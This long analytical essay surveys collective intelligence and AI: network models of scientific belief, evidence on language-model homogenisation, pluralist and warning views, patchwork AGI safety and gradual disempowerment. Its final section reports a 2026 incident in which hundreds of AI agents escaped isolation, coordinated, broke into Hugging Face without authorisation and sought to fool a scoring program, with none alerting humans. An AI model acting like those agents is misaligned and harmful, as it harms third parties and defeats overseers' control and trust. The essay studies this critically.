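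Heylighen's list is a useful set of questions to ask about a popular belief, but it predicts very little. If doctors had stayed with the acid theory, we could have explained that just as easily by authority and conformity. He also calls the criteria approximately independent, which seems doubtful for science, where people often earn authority by having been right before.

### When sharing results leads everyone astray

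Doctors had come close to the bacterial theory much earlier. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer examined samples from over a thousand patients, found no bacteria, probably because he had used the wrong stain, and persuaded most of his colleagues to stop looking. His colleagues read the evidence and changed their minds, as Merton and Longino recommend, but this kept them from the right answer for nearly thirty years.

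Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a computer model to study how this can happen. In a simple version, every doctor knows that the old treatment cures half of all patients, but not whether the new one cures 60 percent or 40 percent.

1. Each doctor starts with some random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
2. Doctors who think it probably is give it to their next ten patients, and the rest use the old one.
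3. They share their results with the colleagues to whom they have a connection.
4. Everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each cure with the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.
5. The doctors repeat this until they are almost certain that the new treatment is better or have all given it up.

Doctors learn nothing new from using the old treatment, since they already know how often it works. If every doctor abandons the new one, nobody produces more evidence about it, so the community stays with the old one forever.

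Suppose the new treatment really cures 60 percent of patients, but four doctors have an unlucky start and cure 19 of their 40 patients instead of the expected 24. Chance alone would produce a result at least this bad about 7 percent of the time. In the last column of the table, the doctors form a ring in which Ana and Chloe each exchange results only with Ben and Dev.

| Doctor | Belief in new treatment at start | Cures out of 10 | Belief if all four share | Belief if they share in a ring |
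|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55% | 3 | 35% | 19% |
| Ben | 60% | 4 | 40% | 23% |
| Chloe | 65% | 6 | 45% | 81% |
| Dev | 60% | 6 | 40% | 60% |

When all four doctors share all their results, their confidence in the better treatment falls below 50 percent and they give it up. In the ring, Chloe never sees Ana's bad results. She and Dev keep using the treatment, and because it works, their later results will probably bring Ben and Ana back to it. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections were, in some conditions, more likely to reach the truth, but took longer. Even when the group gives up the better treatment, each doctor has reasoned correctly from all the evidence she has.

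Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the numbers in the model and found that fewer connections between scientists help only when the problem is hard, meaning that the community and the samples are small and the treatments are nearly equal. If doctors have plenty of patients or the new treatment is much better, a few unlucky results won't mislead everyone, and the connected community learns faster. Rosenstock and colleagues call cutting connections "a robustly poor recommendation". Distrust didn't help either in the simulations that *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) describes, where researchers who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth.

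The ring works because its members keep trying different things for a while, and there are other ways to keep that variety. For example, a funding agency could pay two laboratories to pursue an unpopular theory while everyone still reads everyone else's papers.

### What language models do to variety

If everyone turns to similar language models for ideas, that variety could shrink even among people who never talk to each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests typical of real users and collected 50 answers to each. They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

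For 79 percent of the requests, the average model's answers had a mean similarity to one another above 0.8. The mean similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same developer gave an identical motto for a social media page about success.

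Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original data, they found pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. The share above 0.8 was two to three times as high among all pairs of answers to the same request, so part of the effect remains. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) raises the further concern that the score partly reflects text length.

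Models' preference for river metaphors also shows up without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a comparable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that asking for originality helps a little. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

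People who write with these models seem to become somewhat more alike. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a small homogenising effect, which was stronger when the task left less room for choice. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes research on an art platform where the average novelty of pictures fell after artists adopted image generators, but the artists who used them contributed more novel work in total because they made many more pictures.

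There is conflicting evidence on whether AI narrows scientific research. According to figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrinks by 4.63 percent and engagement between scientists falls by 22 percent. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found little sign of narrowing. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before. Those in computer science had been converging since well before 2022, and most of the apparent convergence in medicine and biology came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. The two findings may be compatible, because AI users could crowd into certain topics without visibly changing a whole field.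 The second paper's measure of variety is also rather insensitive, because two random papers have so little in common that the score is always near its maximum.

### Similar work, different standards

None of this yet shows that anyone's standards have changed. Cooks who follow the same recipe can still disagree about whether the soup is good. Greater uniformity can even help people apply a standard they already hold. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts now carry fainter traces of the author's native language. If reviewers used to mark down unidiomatic English, they may now follow Merton's universalism more closely.

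Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a language model. Those who let it write much of the text were about 69 percent more likely to take neither side. They also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without the model did. So they still had a standard of originality and could see that their essays fell short of it, though they were about as satisfied with the result. The comparison isn't fully random, because participants chose how heavily to use the model.

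What others reward also affects how varied people's writing is. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people copied less of the AI's text under some incentives than under others, and their writing was more varied when they copied less. An editor who rejects predictable stories can therefore preserve some variety even if all her writers use the same model.

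Models can also be used to judge. Developers train language models with reward models, which score possible answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched these ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. If a reward model gives one of several equally liked answers a higher score, training could make a language model less likely to give the others. But the match will inevitably weaken somewhat when only answers of similar quality are compared, just as height predicts success poorly among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall.

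The closest evidence of a change in standards comes from peer review. Language models appear to have written about a fifth of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same 9,000 or so papers. The AI reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance and more to reproducibility and scalability, and their scores averaged a point higher. The researchers relied on software to detect AI reviews and on a language model to sort the reviewers' reasons, so the details may be wrong. Reviewers who handed the job to a language model let a different standard help decide which papers the conference would accept, even if their own views of what makes a paper good hadn't changed.

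Readers can also turn against a word. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", which early chatbots used often, was rare in research papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. They attribute the drop to both model updates and growing public awareness of careless AI writing. If awareness did contribute, scientists came to dislike the word within about two years because of what it suggested about the writer.

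## The plural view of advanced AI: a society of people and machines

People who hold the plural view expect advanced AI to take the form of a society in which billions of people work alongside far more AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Like Heylighen, they expect intelligence to be spread across a network. He trusts the network to become benevolent, but most pluralists expect its members to keep disagreeing and want institutions that can cope with the disagreement.

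### From primate groups to trillions of agents

Evans and colleagues, three members of a research team at Google, published the best-known recent case for this view in March 2026. Their argument has four steps:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence created new social units rather than better individual brains.
2. Language models learn from what people have written to one another, so they are a condensed form of human communication.
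3. The next leap will therefore also be social, a mixed society of people and AI agents.
4. Developers should therefore put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building agents.

For the first step, they say that primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, that language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and that writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than a human lifetime. Writing is the best example, because it transformed what societies could do while brains stayed the same. The primate example is weaker, because in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

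The second step was truer of early language models than it is of current ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing power as learning from human text. For example, a model may practise on thousands of mathematics problems with checkable answers, which teaches it something other than conversation.

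Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They compare the growth of intelligence to the growth of a city. A person may direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI system with many other people in the afternoon.

### Judges, attorneys and juries

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want or ought to want. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child, and think the method cannot scale to billions of agents.

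Evans and colleagues point out that human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They want similar arrangements for AI, which they call institutional alignment, to secure good conduct through roles, rules and mutual checks among agents as well as through each agent's training. For example, an AI system at the labor department might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while another belonging to the courts checks whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional.

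Their point about scale is weaker than it looks, because a developer who corrects a model corrects every copy of it, while parents have to bring up each child separately. A better reason for institutions is that agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of individually aligned models twelve consultancy tasks and a scenario about a software team. Anthropic, which published the work on its alignment blog, reports that the teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical.

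This supports the claim that training each agent is not enough. But a consultancy is also an institution, so putting agents in an organisation is not enough either. Institutional alignment needs the right roles and rules. Evans and colleagues describe some but do not test them.

It also matters a good deal who fills the roles in a court. Judges need legal training and lose their jobs if they take bribes. Evans and colleagues appeal to the American founders' principle that power must check power, which James Madison defended in the *Federalist Papers* in February 1788. That same month, he wrote that republican government depends more than any other form on the virtue of its citizens. Institutions can make up for some bad members, but probably not for a judge, two attorneys and a jury who all want to convict an innocent man.

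### Is superintelligence already here?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks we already live among superintelligences. *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here*, the Columbia Data Science Institute's summary of one of his lectures, reports that he counts markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities among them. *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, in the Harvard Gazette, explains that he calls them superintelligent because they can do things no human can do alone. One of his examples is Kaizen, the practice in Japanese factories after the Second World War of giving workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process. The workers couldn't learn everything about making a car, but they learned enough to improve their own part of the work.

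Whether Weyl is right depends on how much a system must be able to do to count as superintelligent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved the term collective superintelligence for a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many general fields. He thought modern humanity might come close compared with Ice Age people, but no existing company meets his definition, because it would have to far exceed every existing system. Genewein and colleagues also set a high bar, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do the work perhaps ten times faster.

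Weyl can reasonably call a car company superintelligent in his own sense. A machine that met either of the other definitions would still be something new, and his examples don't show that it won't arrive or that we could control it. But they are a reminder that people have centuries of experience governing things more capable than any individual, through methods such as elections, courts and competition law.

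Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call their programme Plurality and set it out in a 2024 book of that name. They want technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. They favour tools such as Polis, which is software for public consultation. Users vote on short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that win support in every group.

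Suppose a town of 70 drivers and 30 cyclists is arguing about a cycle lane. One way to score a statement is to multiply the share of drivers who agree with it by the share of cyclists who agree with it.

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Cyclists who agree | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cycle lane | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 66 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Mend the junction by the school | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 60 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

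The first statement wins a simple vote, but the second has four times the score. The town still has to decide about the cycle lane, though that may be easier after the two sides have fixed the junction together.

Taiwan's civic technologists turned to such tools after protesters occupied the legislature for three weeks in 2014 over a trade deal with China. Community Notes on the social network X use the same idea, appearing under a post only if people with different viewpoints rate them as helpful. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) reports that these notes roughly halve resharing of the posts they annotate.

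This is the most concrete result the pluralists can cite, though it concerns a tool for people rather than a society of AI agents. A note often appears after much of the resharing has happened. Agreement between groups also doesn't make a statement fair, since drivers and cyclists might agree to close the bus station if nobody who takes the bus is voting. The Columbia Data Science Institute's summary concedes that Weyl's proposals raise questions that researchers have barely begun to map.

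Weyl and colleagues also want societies to prepare their institutions, laws and skills for AI, a process they call "reverse alignment". They warn that present AI agents are so helpful that a stranger can trick them into revealing their users' secrets. They recommend that agents, like people, start with small exchanges and extend more trust to partners who prove reliable.

### Living together without agreeing

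Polis is used to find things people agree on, but Joel Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think a society can manage with surprisingly little agreement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024), they ask how people can live together, and answer that people share a sense of what is appropriate in each situation.

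In this theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Lewis required much more, including common knowledge of the convention. A sanction is a word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, such as a frown at someone who answers his phone in a quiet library. A behaviour becomes a norm when people across a community conventionally reward it or punish its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone when talking.

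Leibo and colleagues think people usually follow norms by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. A guest at a funeral recognises the occasion and does what fits it, without calculating the consequences of telling a joke. They accept that this sense of what fits can keep a bad practice going as easily as a good one.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues later applied the theory to alignment in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would come to hold the same values. They find this assumption in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. They propose to do ethics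 without the axiom, much as geometers can drop Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry.

Leibo and colleagues take the image of a quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities with different values are the patches, and courts, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches. A man who loses a lawsuit may think the judge was wrong but accept the verdict because he considers the court legitimate or because the police will enforce it. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to take account of the context they work in, be customisable by communities, keep adapting to approval and disapproval, and answer to several overlapping authorities.

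This is a good argument against building one community's values into every machine. But enough people who disagree about almost everything must still prefer losing in court to fighting in the street. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that plural societies often rely on widely shared rules of procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They go too far when they treat standards for establishing facts as no less culturally contingent than other norms, since antibiotics cured ulcers even in patients whose doctors still blamed stress.

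They also argue that many specialised AI systems would work better than one general system, even if all were equally capable. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support, so a system that has to be acceptable everywhere will be bland. However, a developer can tell the same model which job it is doing, which is roughly what Leibo and colleagues ask for when they say that AI should know its context. The argument therefore supports giving one model different settings rather than building many models.

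Their stronger reason for wanting several systems is political. They think the main danger is that one person, machine or coalition gains overwhelming power, and they would rather design institutions that prevent this than try to remove the desire for power from every agent. They base this on research about human societies, not on trials of AI systems, so it remains unclear whether such institutions could restrain an agent much more capable than the people who built them.

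### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming company Twitch and briefly interim head of OpenAI, wants AI to care about the people around it. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, he calls systems of control fundamentally flawed. His company, Softmax, works on what it calls organic alignment, which its *Train, eval, test, repeat* defines as the process by which individuals learn to form flourishing wholes, as cells form organisms and people form societies.

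*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for Softmax, explains the idea with an online poll. Everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. The best choice depends on what the others are likely to do. Red looks like the rational choice because anyone who presses it is safe, but if 49 out of a hundred people press blue, those 49 die, when two more blue votes would have saved everyone.

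Agarwal reports that language models often choose blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason for longer, though he warns that small differences in wording can change the answer. He suspects that training on mathematics and code teaches models to treat other people's choices as fixed. He wants to train agents among other agents instead, where they would have to bargain, earn a reputation and repair trust after breaking it.

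Softmax has begun to build such places by running leagues of multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. But the writing it lists on its website is all essays, and neither the games nor the essays yet show that an agent that learns to cooperate in a game will treat people well outside it.

The comparison with organisms also raises the question of who belongs to the whole. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment first, intelligence later* objects that organically aligned AI systems might come to regard humans as parasites. Copies of one model resemble the genetically related cells of a body far more than people and machines do. Agarwal acknowledges that the record of cooperation in nature and history includes cancer, slavery and factory farming, in which farmers and slaughterhouses cooperate well at the expense of the animals. He adds that groups of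 AI agents might learn to hide their motives faster than a single system would.

### One model, many copies

The third step in Evans and colleagues' argument moves from the social past of intelligence to its social future. But a pocket calculator relies on a great deal of shared mathematics and still works alone, and a model that has absorbed the results of human discussion might too. Even if the model needs discussion to think well, as the study of dialogue inside reasoning models suggests, it can have that discussion with itself.

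A single system can also copy itself. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split in two, give their copies different parts of a problem and combine the results. They present this as a society, but we should expect to see the same thing if a single system had taken over the social part of thinking.

Genewein and colleagues explain that copies of an AI could be so powerful because digital systems can duplicate their memories as well as their code, and identical systems can share what they learn directly. If present trends in chips, spending and algorithms continued for another decade, about ten billion copies could run for every one that can run today. An AI chief executive might talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

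The report, co-written by Leibo, treats coordination among agents as one of four paths to superintelligence, along with more computing power, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI. Several of these could happen at once. The report suggests that advanced AI might become a market of very different systems, or a vast collective of similar ones, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. Bostrom had also pointed out that a collective whose members become increasingly integrated may become a single mind.

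Pluralists tend to conflate two kinds of plurality. An AI system may think through many voices, and power over AI may be divided among many people or institutions. A company whose million agents debate how to increase its profits has the first kind without the second. Courts and auditors need the second. For example, an agent auditing a hiring algorithm may well miss the same mistake as the agent that wrote it if one is a copy of the other.

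Pluralists can reply that this is why copies won't be enough. A thousand copies of a model can do more work than one, but they add few new ideas. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and that nobody knows how far groups of identical models can become more than the sum of their parts. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams of language models still often fail to match their best member.

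Much useful knowledge is also local and unwritten. A nurse on a night shift knows which patient never complains until something is badly wrong. An AI system would have to work on that ward to learn this, and after a year there it would differ from a copy that had spent the year in a shipyard. As Agarwal points out, even a single dominant AI would have to deal with people, companies and governments.

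I think this is the pluralists' best argument, but it has a limit. A nurse can't give her experience to every other nurse, whereas the copy on the ward might be able to pass everything it has learned to every other copy by morning. The hospital's duty to keep its patients' records private would prevent this, as would the shipyard's wish to keep its methods from rivals. Whether advanced AI stays plural may therefore depend less on the nature of intelligence than on law, ownership and competition.

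In 2026 the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Weyl and colleagues recount that the company disabled the models for every customer within hours. Agents that unrelated customers ran on those models would all have stopped at once. Evans and colleagues complain that worrying about a single superintelligence leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But if it never exists, that may be partly because policies kept any one system or company from becoming dominant.

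## The warning view: networks with goals nobody chose

Dividing advanced AI among many owners can keep any one of them from controlling everything, but it may also leave nobody in control of the whole. People who hold the warning view fear that networks of people and machines will pursue goals that no person chose. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the American philosopher Susan Schneider argues that many of us are already becoming parts of such networks. She finds the older accounts by Heylighen and Goertzel too utopian because these writers did not anticipate misaligned AI, cyberattacks or social media bubbles.

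Schneider also uses the term "global brain" more narrowly than they do. She means a highly intelligent artificial system with worldwide reach that has people among its parts. There could be several, for example one that grows out of Google's services. She doesn't claim that any of them would be conscious or have feelings.

### Schneider's argument

Her argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is hyperintelligent.
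2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, meaning a complex adaptive system with a worldwide presence on the internet that includes leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
3. People become dynamical nodes of that system.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

A hyperintelligent AI is either a superintelligence, which outdoes people at everything, or a savant system, which far outdoes them at some things and does badly at others. A chatbot that writes a ten-page paper in seconds but invents some of the references is a savant system. Schneider therefore holds that the first premise is already true. The premise is easy to accept because the definition includes savant systems, but this also means that a global brain need not be especially wise or even reliable.

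A node is anything that supplies the system with information or does some of its computing. A camera that films a beach only sends information, while a dynamical node also receives it and responds. When someone lingers over an angry post, the platform records what holds their attention and shows them more angry posts, which they linger over too. This takes only a phone, so Schneider's argument doesn't depend on brain implants. Schneider considers the premise about nodes true as well. Strictly, though, nobody can be a node of a global brain unless one exists, and she has shown only that people are in feedback loops with present AI services.

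She leaves open whether a global brain exists, because it might have abilities nobody has detected and governments may run secret networks that draw on the public ones. But in January 2025 she expected the second premise to come true within five to ten years, if it wasn't true already.

Even if all four of Schneider's premises are true, the network may have no goals of its own. She distinguishes an autonomous global brain, which forms and pursues goals that its owners may neither want nor understand, from a "leashed in" one, which an organisation controls. A government could still do great harm by using a leashed global brain to watch everybody, but somebody would have chosen that goal.

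### A bank and its customers

The fourth premise moves from being in a feedback loop with a system to being part of it, and Schneider gives it no separate defence. Suppose a bank's software raises a customer's credit limit because her income has risen. She spends more, and the software adjusts the limit again. She and the bank exchange information and respond to each other, but nobody would call her part of the bank. The cashier is part of the bank because it directs his work and has to answer for his mistakes, whereas the customer has her own purposes and can take her money elsewhere.

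Schneider could reply that a global brain is more like an economy than a bank. The customer is part of the economy, and economies are among Schneider's examples of complex adaptive systems. But people have belonged to economies for thousands of years, so belonging to a large system is not in itself alarming. It matters more how much the system can influence its members and how easily they can leave.

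Schneider has better evidence on both points. Social media companies hold people's attention by showing them emotionally charged material, and she fears that chatbots will use the same methods on people who trust them as advisers or companions. Leaving can also be hard, since an employee whose whole office edits documents on Google Docs can't really refuse to use it. These worries would be just as serious if the users weren't part of a global brain.

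She uses the term dissolvence for the freedom that parts lose when they form a whole. A cell in a body can no longer do much of what it could do alone, but the body processes information more efficiently. People who form a community also give up some freedom. Garrido made a similar objection to Heylighen's comparison of society with an organism.

Losing options isn't always bad. Drivers who all keep to the left lose half the road, but they can travel much faster than if everyone drove where they liked. They accept the rule because they benefit from it themselves. But people, unlike skin cells that die for the body, have wishes that need to be considered, so a more efficient whole doesn't by itself justify what its members have lost.

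### Systems with many owners

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two online sellers were asking absurd prices for a textbook about flies. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round of repricing multiplied both prices by about 1.27, which is enough to turn a hundred dollars into more than twenty million in about fifty rounds. The more expensive copy eventually reached over 23 million dollars. Each program's rule made some sense on its own, but neither seller wanted the result.

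Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian call a far larger version of this the megasystem control problem. The usual AI control problem is how to control a single system that can outthink us. A megasystem consists of many connected AI services, and when different organisations own them, each can adjust only its own. Rival companies may also train their systems in ways that conflict. Schneider says studying one chatbot to predict such a network is like studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

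The sellers' problem was easy to solve because either of them could end it by changing one number. A similar problem would be much harder to solve if it involved thousands of companies, if nobody knew which interaction was causing the harm, or if the first company to stop lost its customers to the rest. Schneider adds that no company or government has authority over a whole network with many owners. Courts and regulators already deal with some harms that many companies cause together, such as air pollution, but they first have to know who is contributing.

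This may be difficult because of what she calls the network identification problem. One app can send data to several overlapping networks that use it for different purposes. Even specialists may be unable to tell where a network ends, and users can't judge the reliability of a source whose parts they can't identify. The same difficulty makes Schneider's claim hard to test. If a global brain could exist unnoticed, failing to find one is weak evidence against it, but the possibility of a hidden one doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

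She cites an OpenAI experiment as evidence that AI systems could combine in harmful ways. Teams of agents in the experiment played hide-and-seek and learned to hoard objects. The result is weak support for her fear, because the researchers rewarded the agents for winning and hoarding helped them win.

### General intelligence in pieces

Researchers at Google DeepMind have a related worry about how artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might arise. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (December 2025) argued that AGI might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

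Suppose a company wants to open a shop in Lisbon. One AI agent translates, another handles Portuguese tax law, a third searches for premises and a fourth has permission to pay. None could open the shop alone, but together they might. The company has good reason to combine them if specialised agents are cheaper than a single system that can do everything. A laboratory that tested the agents separately would find four limited systems and could miss what they can do together.

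Tomašev and colleagues present this as a hypothesis worth taking seriously, and say that researchers have given it far less attention than the idea of a single general system. Teams of language models have performed disappointingly, which is a reason for doubt, though a team may gain more when its members have different tools or permissions than when they only offer different opinions.

They propose several protections beyond training each agent. Agents would deal with one another inside a virtual "sandbox economy", with a boundary between it and the human economy. Market rules would govern their transactions. Auditors could check records, agents would have reputations they could lose, and overseers would look for dangers that arise from the group as a whole.

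The boundary can be impermeable, so that nothing the agents do affects the outside economy, or semi-permeable, so that only some transactions cross it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that higher-risk industries may need to test agents behind an impermeable boundary first. It predicts that without deliberate design, agents will join the existing economy. A sealed economy is safest but least useful, because its agents can't do anything outside it, such as rent a shop for someone. Whoever opens the boundary has to decide which transactions are harmless, but transactions that each look harmless may be dangerous in combination.

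### When institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that networks could also stop serving people without any AI system becoming generally intelligent or trying to take over. They say economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI does more of the work, people lose some of the influence that comes from being needed.

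In October 1975, about nine in ten women in Iceland stopped work, including housework, for a day. Schools and factories closed, and the following year parliament passed a law on equal treatment. The strike worked because the country couldn't manage without the women's labor. If machines had been doing that labor, a strike would have changed very little.

This outcome can happen even if no one wants it. A company that waits a day for a manager to approve an order will lose business to one whose software replies in a second. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who described in 2023 how this competition could lead automated companies to prefer dealing with each other, until whole industries can operate without people.

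This is a serious problem for Heylighen's challenge propagation model, which does little for people who have nothing to offer in return. In his account, those people might be an unlucky minority, but they could be almost everyone if machines could do everything more cheaply.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet politicians in many countries try hard to please them because they vote. People could keep their influence in the same way after machines took their jobs. But elections also depend on officials who count the votes and soldiers who refuse to support a coup. If AI systems replaced those officials and soldiers too, the right to vote would depend on the systems, or on whoever gave them orders.

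*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment commonly assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption. But if AI badly damaged the economy or the state, it might also cut off the money, electricity and chips that its developers need to keep improving it. A scenario in which people slowly lose influence while the economy prospers avoids this objection, so it is more plausible.

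### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. OpenAI called this the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, read the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

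OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way, so the task was impossible for many agents. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 used the main message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one experimental model, and the rest on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

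The agents divided up the work. One agent with plenty of computing budget left took over the notes of another that had the same task, then assigned jobs to hundreds of others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received assignments that could be traced to it. Other agents led the attack itself and gave each agent a "lane" to work in. So the group had several coordinators but no single leader, which fits Schneider's description of a complex adaptive system with hubs.

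The group also developed conventions. An agent could call a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering with shared work, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. Nobody used the first, but the second received messages, and other agents adopted the idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages in a way others could verify.

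In their reasoning, agents called one another "peers" and the group a "collective" or "swarm". Some took risks for the group that were likely to end their own attempt at the task. One agent wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." This resembles dissolvence, but many of the agents that took such risks believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the secret code too early, and so had little to lose.

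Wijk and colleagues had AI agents look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have more than one motive:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
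| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes. But they believed the scoring program would read the records of their work and reject a code they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Hundreds of agents discussed the problem for days without correcting this mistake, which they had taken from the same published paper about the test.

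Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. During the attack, another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. More often, agents noted the problem and carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At most six agents in about 1,300 transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

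The figures make these findings look more certain than they are. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and didn't carefully check the motives in the table. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

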